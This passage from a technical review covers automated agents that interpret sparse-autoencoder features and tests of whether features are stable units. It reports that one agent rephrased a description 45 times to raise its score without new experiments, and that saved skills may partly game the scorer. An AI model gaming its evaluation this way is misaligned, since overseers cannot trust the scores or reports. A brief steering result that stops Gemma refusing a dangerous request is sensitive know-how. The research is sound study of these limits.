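SAGE uses GPT-5 in four roles. One reads the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses, another writes test texts, and the other two interpret the activations and decide what to do next. They can accept, reject or refine a hypothesis, or keep it and try a different text. For a feature that activates on locks in computer code, which control access to shared data, the tests included "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate. SAGE can accept several hypotheses for the same feature, but they all start from the top examples, which often misrepresent a feature's other activations.

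Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built FeatureExplainer to follow their automated feature search. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It ranks the competing hypotheses on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and Cohen's *d*, and averages the ranks. The measure on which a hypothesis scores worst suggests how to revise it. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the hypothesis is too broad.

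Considering rival hypotheses throughout an investigation helps with features that have more than one meaning. After four revisions for one Gemma 2 feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" were still the two best hypotheses, with average ranks of 2.3 and 2.6. The agent marked the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one. For another feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was informal French.

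*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) focuses on features that are hard to interpret. Its agents' descriptions predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to fire on tokens that express conceptual parallelism. Some features that look uninterpretable may therefore only be hard to describe in a single attempt.

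### How much the loop improves descriptions

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that raise the feature above half its highest activation in the top examples. Averaged over the 12 layers tested, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The gap was smaller for predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted and true activations on text not used to write the description, where SAGE scored 0.71 and Neuronpedia 0.64. Predictive accuracy is the better guide because SAGE accepts a hypothesis when text written from it activates the feature, so it in effect optimizes for generative accuracy.

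Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised hypothesis ranked above the original one-shot label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each label competed against up to four revisions. With four, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time even if all five hypotheses were equally good. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. The French example shows that a revision can fix a bad label, but the win rates don't show that revisions are better on average. Comparing only the final revision with the original label, on new texts, would test this directly.

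Two other studies found no overall gain. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked 50 labels written by Delphi, one-shot labelling software from the research group EleutherAI. They judged 19 inadequate. Seven had the wrong scope, seven described a feature's input when its output would have explained it better, two were false and three were hard to read. They then built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model. On 27 features, the agent's descriptions scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's.

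In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the related task of explaining what attention heads and MLP layers studied in six published analyses do. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component. It matched the published explanations about as well as a model that answered in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results.

### Separate hypotheses for input and output

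All of these systems mainly describe what activates a feature. DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), the system from *From Input to Output* (September 2026), writes three hypotheses for each feature. The input hypothesis describes what activates it, the output hypothesis describes what it promotes, and the functional hypothesis explains how the two are connected. For example, if a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the functional hypothesis would be that mentions of cats make affectionate language more likely.

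To score the input hypothesis, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. Coverage is the share of the first group on which the feature fires, and boundary rejection is the share of the second on which it does not. The input score is their harmonic mean:

input score = 2 × coverage × boundary rejection / (coverage + boundary rejection)

Suppose the hypothesis is "cats", and the feature fires on 9 of 10 prompts about cats but stays silent on only 5 of 10 prompts about dogs and lions. Coverage is 0.9 and boundary rejection is 0.5. The input score is their harmonic mean, 0.64, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. If the feature fired on every prompt of both kinds, the harmonic mean would be zero, but the ordinary average would be 0.5. A hypothesis passes only if both components are at least 0.8. DAFI recalculates the threshold for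 "firing" for each hypothesis, so the feature can count as silent on a near miss even if it fires weakly.

For the output score, DAFI amplifies the feature in texts that activate it and records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A model then judges which of these tokens fit the output hypothesis:

output score = (rises that fit − falls that fit) / all rises

Each term is a sum of logit changes, with decreases counted as positive numbers. Suppose amplification raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The hypothesis "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words that describe animals" also fits "fierce", so it scores (5 − 2)/6 = 0.5, which barely passes. An earlier version of the score counted only the promoted tokens, so a vague hypothesis could score well by covering all of them.

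A language model scores the functional hypothesis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher passes. If any part fails, the agent gathers more evidence or rewrites that part, for up to ten rounds.

DAFI can also look for triggers without a large body of text, by running almost every token in the vocabulary through the model in a very short context. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for one feature were mostly the English word "the", but the scan found triggers missing from those examples, such as "Nei" and "Nella", which led to a hypothesis about Italian words meaning "in the". Another feature fired on none of 255,994 tokens when each was tested alone. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, the feature fired on 39 of them, including "flawless" and "manageable".

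For a single feature, the scans process 87% fewer tokens than Neuronpedia's pass through its text collection. For 100 features, they process 86% more, because one pass through the text collection covers all the features, while the agent ran its follow-up scans separately for each one.

### DAFI's results and costs

DAFI's comparison covers 100 features from Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Token Change, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' work on output descriptions, labels a feature using the tokens that become more likely when it is amplified. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, worked on only 25 features because of its cost.

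| Method | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token Change | – | 27.8% | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |

DAFI's advantage over SAGE comes mostly from boundary rejection, which was 91.2% for DAFI and 72.8% for SAGE. Coverage differed by only 7 points. This is consistent with the methods' designs, since DAFI revises a hypothesis until it passes a boundary test and SAGE was never designed for that test. The output comparison with Token Change is also uneven, because DAFI could see its output score and try again, and it used about 157 times as many tokens. The result shows that repeated attempts can raise the output score, but a fairer baseline would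 give Token Change several attempts and keep the best.

In a larger set of 250 features, 8% passed all three tests at first and 80% passed after revision. Part of this increase may be due to luck. The published layer averages are all multiples of 0.004, which suggests that DAFI used only five prompts of each kind (with 50 features per layer, one prompt out of five changes the average by 0.2/50, or 0.004). With five prompts, a hypothesis whose true coverage and boundary rejection are both 0.7, too low to pass, would still have a 28% chance of getting at least four out of five on both. If three rounds each used new prompts, its chance of passing at least once would be 63%. When the pass mark for the input components was raised to 0.9, the overall pass rate after revision fell from 80% to 49.6%. A final test on perhaps 50 new prompts of each kind, written after the agent has stopped, would remove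 most of this uncertainty.

DAFI also saves successful revisions as written "skills" for later features. After it had worked on 120 features, 92% of a separate set of 50 passed all three tests, up from 58%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. The skills also helped on 100 features from Qwen3-1.7B, raising the input score from 75.3% to 80.5% and the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%. Although these features were new to the agent, it had developed its skills under the same scoring, so they may partly be ways to satisfy the scorer. The lower scores on Qwen also suggest that investigators may get worse results elsewhere than on Gemma Scope.

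### Features that promote something other than their trigger

For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and output hypotheses passed. A language model sorted these features by how each feature's triggers were related to the tokens it promoted, and the researchers reviewed the sorting.

| Relation | Share | Example trigger | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
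| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

In total, 70.7% of the features promoted something that was not equivalent to their trigger. For example, one feature fires on text about tourism and makes the names of destinations more likely. The label "tourism" would describe its input accurately but leave out this effect. Another feature fires on text about eligibility for a programme and promotes "apply" and "file". We would expect this pattern from a model trained to predict the next token, since the most useful prediction after a word is seldom the same word.

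The exact percentages are much less certain. Equivalent and Shift features are hard to tell apart. One feature labeled Shift fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", which many readers would call the same concept. Two researchers who independently sorted a sample of 40 features agreed on only 70% of the labels. The 63.7% comes from a random sample of 215 features, so it is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, and disagreement over labels could move it further.

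The share of Breaks may also be too low. The functional rubric gives the lowest score when there is no supported relation between input and output, so a feature with no such relation cannot pass, however accurately the agent describes it. The agent therefore has a reason to keep looking for a connection, and the model that sorts the features is given the resulting functional hypothesis and its score. An easy way to test how readily the judge accepts weak connections would be to pair the input description of each feature with the output description of another, have the agent write a functional hypothesis for each false pair, and count how many pass.

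### How reliable the model judges are

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote DAFI's hypotheses and also did most of the scoring. The input score depends least on DeepSeek's judgment because the activations come from the model under study, although DeepSeek still wrote the prompts. To check the other two scores, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol judge the same evidence without seeing DeepSeek's scores or reasons. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. The 80.4% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because two judges that each passed 80% of hypotheses at random would still agree 68% of the time. The rank correlation between the two models' functional scores was 0.65.

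The functional scores agreed better with human ratings. Two researchers rated how plausible the functional hypotheses were for the 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Their pass decisions matched the system's for 95% and 92.5% of the features. But both raters had co-written the paper, and the sample was chosen to include low, middle and high scores, which makes agreement easier than it would be if the hypotheses were similar in quality. The raters also judged plausibility, and a plausible account of how tourism leads to "Malibu" can still be wrong about what the feature does in the model.

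Even a consistent judge can give higher scores to the wrong kind of description. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked experienced interpretability researchers to describe the same 27 features, using prompt tests and steering. Their descriptions averaged 67.6%, well below those of the agent and Delphi. For one feature, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" had a detection score of 97.5%, while a human description that also mentioned "thus far" and "to date" got 59%. The researchers suggest that many features are too messy for any short description to score well, which may be true but doesn't explain why the more careful descriptions scored worse. A likelier reason is that the scoring model had trouble applying descriptions with several conditions.

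The agent adapted its behavior to these scores. In one run, it tested four theories, then rephrased its description 45 times for a 2% improvement without running any more experiments. It rarely used steering, because knowing a feature's effect on the output did not raise the detection or fuzzing score. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi.

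### What a person should still check

The agent's log is a good place to start checking its work. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that their agent sometimes reached a correct description and then revised it into a worse one, or forgot an early result by the end of a long run. The log also shows whether the near misses were close enough to the concept to test the description. In DAFI, one standard repair for low boundary rejection is to add exclusions to the hypothesis. An investigator should check that these exclusions also hold for new examples and don't just list the prompts that failed.

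An agent's interventions need the same controls as a human researcher's. DAFI amplifies a feature to see what it promotes, but none of its three scores requires ablation on ordinary text or a comparison with matched features, so a feature can pass all three even if the model hardly uses it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando included some controls when their agent looked for a feature connected with explosives. When the feature was steered with a strong negative value, Gemma 2 2B stopped refusing a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally. This is evidence of a specific effect on refusal, but it comes from only a few prompts and a negative value that the feature never takes in normal use.

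Rediscovering a famous feature is weak evidence that an agent can investigate a new one, so a feature that nobody has written about is a better test. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, had memorised the published findings for at least one of their six tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial clues.

A published human explanation can also be wrong. One published analysis used by Haklay and colleagues describes an attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", but their agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. When an agent and a researcher disagree about a feature, the investigator should write down what each description predicts and test both on text that neither has seen.

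## Checking whether the feature is a stable unit

The tests so far take the feature as given, but it came from a single autoencoder with a chosen size and random initial weights. If a slightly different training run would have produced other features, even an accurate interpretation may describe the original run more than it describes the language model.

Investigators look for the same feature among the model's neurons, in a second model, in larger and smaller autoencoders, and in autoencoders trained from another random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. They also apply their methods to models and autoencoders with random parts, to see how much of the evidence would appear even then.

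### The nearest neuron

Bricken and colleagues used three methods to search for a neuron equivalent to the Arabic feature. In one, they looked for Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any, with one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic.

In this autoencoder, the feature's decoder direction has one coefficient for each of the layer's 512 neurons. If the feature merely copied a neuron, one coefficient would be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Instead, 27 coefficients had a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three with the largest magnitudes were negative.

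A combination of many neurons could still behave much like one of them, so the team also correlated the feature's activations with every neuron's over about 40 million examples. They trust this search more than the coefficients because in earlier experiments it occasionally found a similar neuron that the coefficients had not revealed. The Hebrew feature's best match was the neuron for a mixture of non-English languages that also best matched the Arabic feature, but the correlation was only 0.1. Text is seldom in two languages at once, so several languages can share a neuron with little interference. The neuron closest to the base64 feature had a correlation of 0.18 with it and also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

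Features are normally spread over many neurons. In a comment published with the study, the researcher Neel Nanda reported that in an autoencoder for another one-layer model, about 4% of the decoder directions were well explained by a single neuron each, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread more widely. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, but an investigator studying one of its features can still search the examples and activations of neurons in earlier layers.

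### The same feature in a second model

Bricken and colleagues looked for the Arabic feature's match in their second transformer by comparing its activations with those of every feature in that model's autoencoder over about 41 million tokens. The best match had a correlation of 0.91. The best matches for the DNA, Hebrew and base64 features had correlations of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85.

These four features have closer matches in the second autoencoder than most features do. Across the whole autoencoder, the median best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This gap may be partly because each feature had about 4,000 candidates to match and each neuron had only 512. A poor match may only mean that the second autoencoder split the same material into different features.

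The logit weights of the two Arabic features agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.23. This correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, but most of a feature's logit weights seem to be interference, which would not be expected to recur in another model. Suppose a feature raises 50 tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,000 by 3 in both models, and every weight also has independent noise in each model with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is then only 0.18, even though the models agree on the 50 tokens that matter.

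The most extreme case was a pair of features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token with a high weight in both models.

To compare the features' effects more fairly, the team multiplied each feature's activation on a token by its logit weight for the token that came next. This gives little influence to tokens that never follow the feature. By this measure, features that fired on the same text in both models generally also helped predict the same tokens. An investigator can also use the comparison to clean up a list of promoted tokens. If an odd token has a high logit weight for a feature in one model but not for the matching feature in another, the high weight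 is probably interference and should not shape the interpretation.

Comparing two models with the same design and training data is only a weak test of universality, the idea that different models learn the same features. Bricken and colleagues had somewhat stronger evidence for base64 features, because an earlier Anthropic study had found a base64 neuron in models with a different activation function.

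### When one feature becomes several

An autoencoder with 512 features for the same model had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. This is feature splitting, in which narrower features replace a broad one as the autoencoder grows.

One of the three features fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits much lower weights. This is probably because the tokenizer usually combines two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. Having separate features for letters and digits looks arbitrary to a human reader but helps the model predict the next token.

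The third feature had no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg". Each base64 character stands for six binary digits, so four characters encode three bytes. The characters I, C, A and g stand for 8, 2, 0 and 32:

001000 000010 000000 100000 → 00100000 00100000 00100000

Each group of eight bits on the right is 32, which represents a space in ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation. The token therefore encodes six spaces. This suggested that the feature responds to base64 strings that contain ordinary text. Other base64 strings may contain images or compressed data.

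To check, the team decoded the top examples of all three features. An excerpt may begin in the middle of a group of four characters, so they chose the part of each example that gave the most printable text. This choice would favour the hypothesis for any feature, so comparing the three is important. The third feature's top examples contained readable ASCII, while none of the top examples for the other two did.

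The model can make this distinction without decoding anything. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so the first character of each group of four can only be one of 32, A to Z or a to f, and the feature could be detecting this skew. A direct test would be to encode the same passage twice, once as plain text and once after compression, and compare the activations.

Templeton and colleagues saw similar splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoder with about 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. Features may split much further in larger autoencoders. In notes that Anthropic published in July 2024, Chris Olah wrote that the team had found features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but that Claude also had information about its small coffee shops. He estimated that this implied at least a hundred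 times as many features.

To link features across autoencoders of different sizes, Bricken and colleagues compared two features' activations on only the tokens where the first fires, then on only those where the second fires, and kept the higher similarity. A narrow feature that fires on a tenth of a broad feature's tokens would look different from it across all of the broad feature's tokens, but similar on the tokens they share. A feature for "the" in mathematical text, for example, became several in larger autoencoders, including one for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Features also merge, so the resulting map is not a simple tree.

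Splitting seldom weakens the case that a feature is specific, since narrower features tend to be more specific, but it does weaken any claim that a feature is *the* feature for base64 or San Francisco. The correlation between the base64 feature and its proxy, described earlier, is low partly because the comparison used only one of the three base64 features.

### Absorption

In feature splitting, the narrower features often form a visible pattern, like letters and digits. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption*, using a task in which a language model has to name the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to fire on words that begin with S but did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and it also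 encoded that the word begins with S.

Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Suppose every word beginning with S adds a unit vector *s* to the activation, and "short" also adds a unit vector *t* at right angles to *s*.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" feature | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Activation of the S feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
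| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both versions reconstruct "short" perfectly and treat other words the same way, but absorption lowers the penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption frees one of the *k* places for another feature. The S feature's encoder can keep it inactive on "short" by using the weights *s* − *t*, which give 0 for *s* + *t* and 1 for other words beginning with S.

Absorption looks like poor sensitivity, but an absorbed feature misses the same words every time, while a feature that is merely close to a TopK cutoff may fire on one sentence about its concept and not on a paraphrase. If "short" makes up 2% of the words starting with S in a test, a feature that always misses "short" can still have an overall sensitivity of 98%.

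Finding the absorbing feature takes three steps:

1. Check that the model still represents the concept on the missed words. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognise first letters. If it identifies "short" as an S word, the information is there even though the S feature is silent.
2. List the features that fire on the missed words but seldom elsewhere, and compare their decoder directions with the general feature's. In the example above, the cosine similarity would be 0.71.
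3. Ablate each candidate and measure whether the model gets worse at naming the first letter.

The Arabic feature doesn't fire on "al-", where another Arabic feature does. This fits the pattern, although Bricken and colleagues did not test for absorption. If absorption is the cause, "fires only on Arabic script" is still true, but an estimate of how much the model relies on recognising the script will be too low if it is based on ablating the main feature. The absorbing feature also needs a fuller description, because "fires on the word 'short'" would be accurate but would leave out part of what the feature contributes.

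### Whether any size gives the right units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information, while others only replaced features it already had. Leask and colleagues also trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions themselves, which broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

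The first experiment is good evidence that small autoencoders are incomplete. The second is less conclusive. It shows that the Einstein direction resembles a sum of other directions, but the model may not build or use it in pieces. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar effects tend to have similar directions, so we would expect a direction for one German scientist to resemble those for others. Both experiments undermine the claim that Einstein is one of the model's basic units, but they don't undermine measurements of what the Einstein feature fires on or does to the output.

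### Different random seeds

Changing the seed is a stricter test than changing the size, since everything else can stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with different seeds on identical data in an identical order. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity of the encoder and decoder vectors. The pairs fell into two groups, close matches and poor matches, and only 42% of the features counted as shared. In an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

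An average like this does not show whether a particular feature would reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of them, but few features were close to that figure. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

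| | Stable: found in at least 95% of runs | Unstable: found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which the average feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels containing the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Labels containing the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Given only a feature's label, GPT-5 could tell whether the feature was stable with an accuracy of 0.88. A label about word fragments or punctuation therefore suggests that the feature may be unstable. The unstable features also contributed less to the model's performance. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their weaker and rarer activations, still harmed reconstruction and prediction much less.

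These results partly answer Paulo and Belrose's objection, since the features that carry most of the information in this setting do recur. The team also argues that unstable features are not just noise. Individual directions change from run to run, but together they occupy a similar region of activation space, which each autoencoder divides differently. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, so even two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a lot. The more convincing evidence is a classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one run and did almost as well on another.

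An investigator can check a feature with three new training runs instead of 96, because most features are either very stable or very unstable. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs has a 99% chance of appearing in at least two of the three, while one that reappears in 5% of runs has less than a 1% chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each run took about 12 hours on a single A100 processor, so three more are practical for an important case.

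A similar decoder direction is not quite enough to show that two features are the same, since the matching direction in Bal's example never fired. The investigator should also compare the encoder weights, or the activations on real text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if both its encoder and its decoder match. Its autoencoders trained on less data performed as well as a larger reference run on several standard measures, but according to the paper, similar performance does not guarantee the same features.

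If a feature does not recur in other autoencoders, many of the earlier results still hold. It can have high specificity, and its measured effects are real effects of changing the model's activations. But the other autoencoders represent the same activity with different features, so there is little reason to treat it as a natural unit of the model.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features with the largest ablation effects were less reproducible than other features in seven of ten language models. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

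The cause is a few extremely large values in the residual stream, often on the first token of a text. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention almost regardless of their content. These values are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations in the middle layers of the ten models.

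A TopK autoencoder can build this component in many ways, because it limits how many features fire but not how strongly. Suppose the component points along (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One run might learn the directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) and give each an activation of 10. Another might learn (0.4, 0.92) and (0.4, −0.92), with activations of 12.5. Both runs reconstruct the component exactly, but with different features.

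Ablation then gives a misleading result. If we remove the first run's (0.5, 0.87) feature, the activation becomes (5, −8.7). The −8.7 was not in the original activation. It appears because the removed feature no longer cancels the vertical part of the remaining one. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the principal component. This reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. The damage therefore comes mostly from disrupting the cancellation between features, and is poor evidence that the model uses the ablated feature for anything.

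A penalty on the size of the activations mostly solves the problem. In the example, the two runs need total activations of 20 and 25, while one feature along (1, 0) would need 10, so the penalty is lowest for the single feature. Adding this kind of penalty to the GPT-2 autoencoder raised the share of recurring features among its top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. ReLU autoencoders, which already have such a penalty, reached 95 to 100% in every model tested. The autoencoder with the Arabic feature is a ReLU autoencoder.

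For an existing TopK autoencoder, the investigator can compute the cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and the first principal component. Delisle and Tan excluded features whose squared similarity was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7 to 3.9% of them. Of the 50 most important remaining features, 77.5 to 96% recurred. In GPT-2, ablating a top-50 feature increased the loss by an average of 0.097 before the exclusion and 0.013 after it, so most of the apparent importance had come from the excluded features.

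This also explains an apparent conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable features matter more. The features that rebuild the principal component dominate a list of the top 50, but they are only about 1% of the dictionary, so they have little weight in a random sample. The two Gemma 2 models were unaffected, with 87% and 92% of their top features recurring, which is reassuring for the many case studies that use them. However, removing the component did not eliminate seed dependence across whole dictionaries, where between 44% and 68% of features recurred.

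The same large values can inflate an autoencoder's reconstruction score. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the principal component unexplained.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights, described earlier, mostly produced features for single tokens, many of them easy to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each. As a harsher control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token,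 so no token had a consistent embedding.

On fuzzing, labels for the harsher control scored close to chance, while labels for the models with random weights scored far better. In the larger models, labels for the random-weight versions scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, so the earlier warning about high label scores also applies to models with more than one layer.

The features themselves differed between the random and trained models. In one model with random weights, a feature fired on "Stark" in the town name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the character name Tony Stark. Its automatic label described people or entities with authority over something, but the examples shared only a token. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, and some still fitted their labels well. In the random models, features that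 fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse labels.

Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores are insufficient, but they do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. A good way to check a single feature is to test it on the same token with different meanings and on different tokens with the same meaning. If the feature follows the meaning in both tests, it is not just a token detector. Evidence about the feature's effects on the model's predictions also remains valid, because a model with random weights has no useful predictions for a feature to improve.

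*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder instead. Besides the versions with a frozen encoder or decoder, described earlier, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained a "soft-frozen" one, whose decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

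| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also came close to the trained one on automatic labels, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. The team concludes that these measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They calculate that soft-freezing almost certainly prevents a direction from reaching a cosine similarity of 1 with a given true feature.

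But the limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. For comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move a long way towards a real concept, so its good scores don't show that random directions would do as well.

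The fully frozen versions are better controls, and they did worse at editing facts. One such edit tries to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French. The score averages the success of the edit and the absence of side effects, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and the frozen decoder scored only 0.55. But the frozen decoder came close to the trained version at predicting a concept from one feature. A feature selected by contrasting two groups of texts therefore needs to be compared with the best feature from a frozen autoencoder, found by the same search.

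The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, a TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of them and three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Real activations are more structured, so these percentages may not carry over, but the unstable features in GPT-2 also fired less often than the stable ones. Checking across seeds is therefore most worthwhile for rare features.

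## What an explanation of one feature leaves out

A feature can pass every test described so far and still explain very little of what the model does. Its autoencoder only partly reproduces the model's activations, and the model may represent some concepts in ways that no single feature can capture.

### What the autoencoder misses

To find out how much of an MLP layer's work their features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared this with the damage from removing the layer altogether:

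loss recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the layer − original loss)

The team reports that the autoencoder with the Arabic feature recovered 79% of the loss added by removing the layer. For example, if the original loss were 3.0 and removing the layer raised it to 4.0, using the reconstruction would give a loss of 3.21. Another autoencoder, with 131,072 features and a lower sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. The team expects a long tail, in which each further gain takes more features than the last.

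The 79% also measures the features, not anyone's explanation of them. The test uses every feature's true activations, including weak ones that don't fit the interpretation. A stricter test would replace each activation with the value that the feature's written description predicts. The team considered this, but estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. It is therefore unknown how much of the loss the descriptions could recover.

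Templeton and colleagues tested whether their sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were missing features for particular concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features with the highest activations on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label referred specifically to the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name many streets in them, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. This method would miss a feature that ranked below fifth or had a poor label, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

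Rare concepts were the most likely to have no feature. The team checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In an autoencoder where *N* features ever fired, a concept that occurred about once in *N* tokens had roughly even odds of having its own feature. For the largest autoencoder, *N* was about 12 million. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working features to have even odds. Failing to find a feature for a rare concept therefore probably reflects the autoencoder's size more than anything about the model.

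### Why a missing feature does not mean missing information

Several features can together identify a concept that none of them identifies alone. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an autoencoder could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Five on-off features have 32 combinations, so in principle they could give each of London's 32 boroughs its own combination without any feature for an individual borough.

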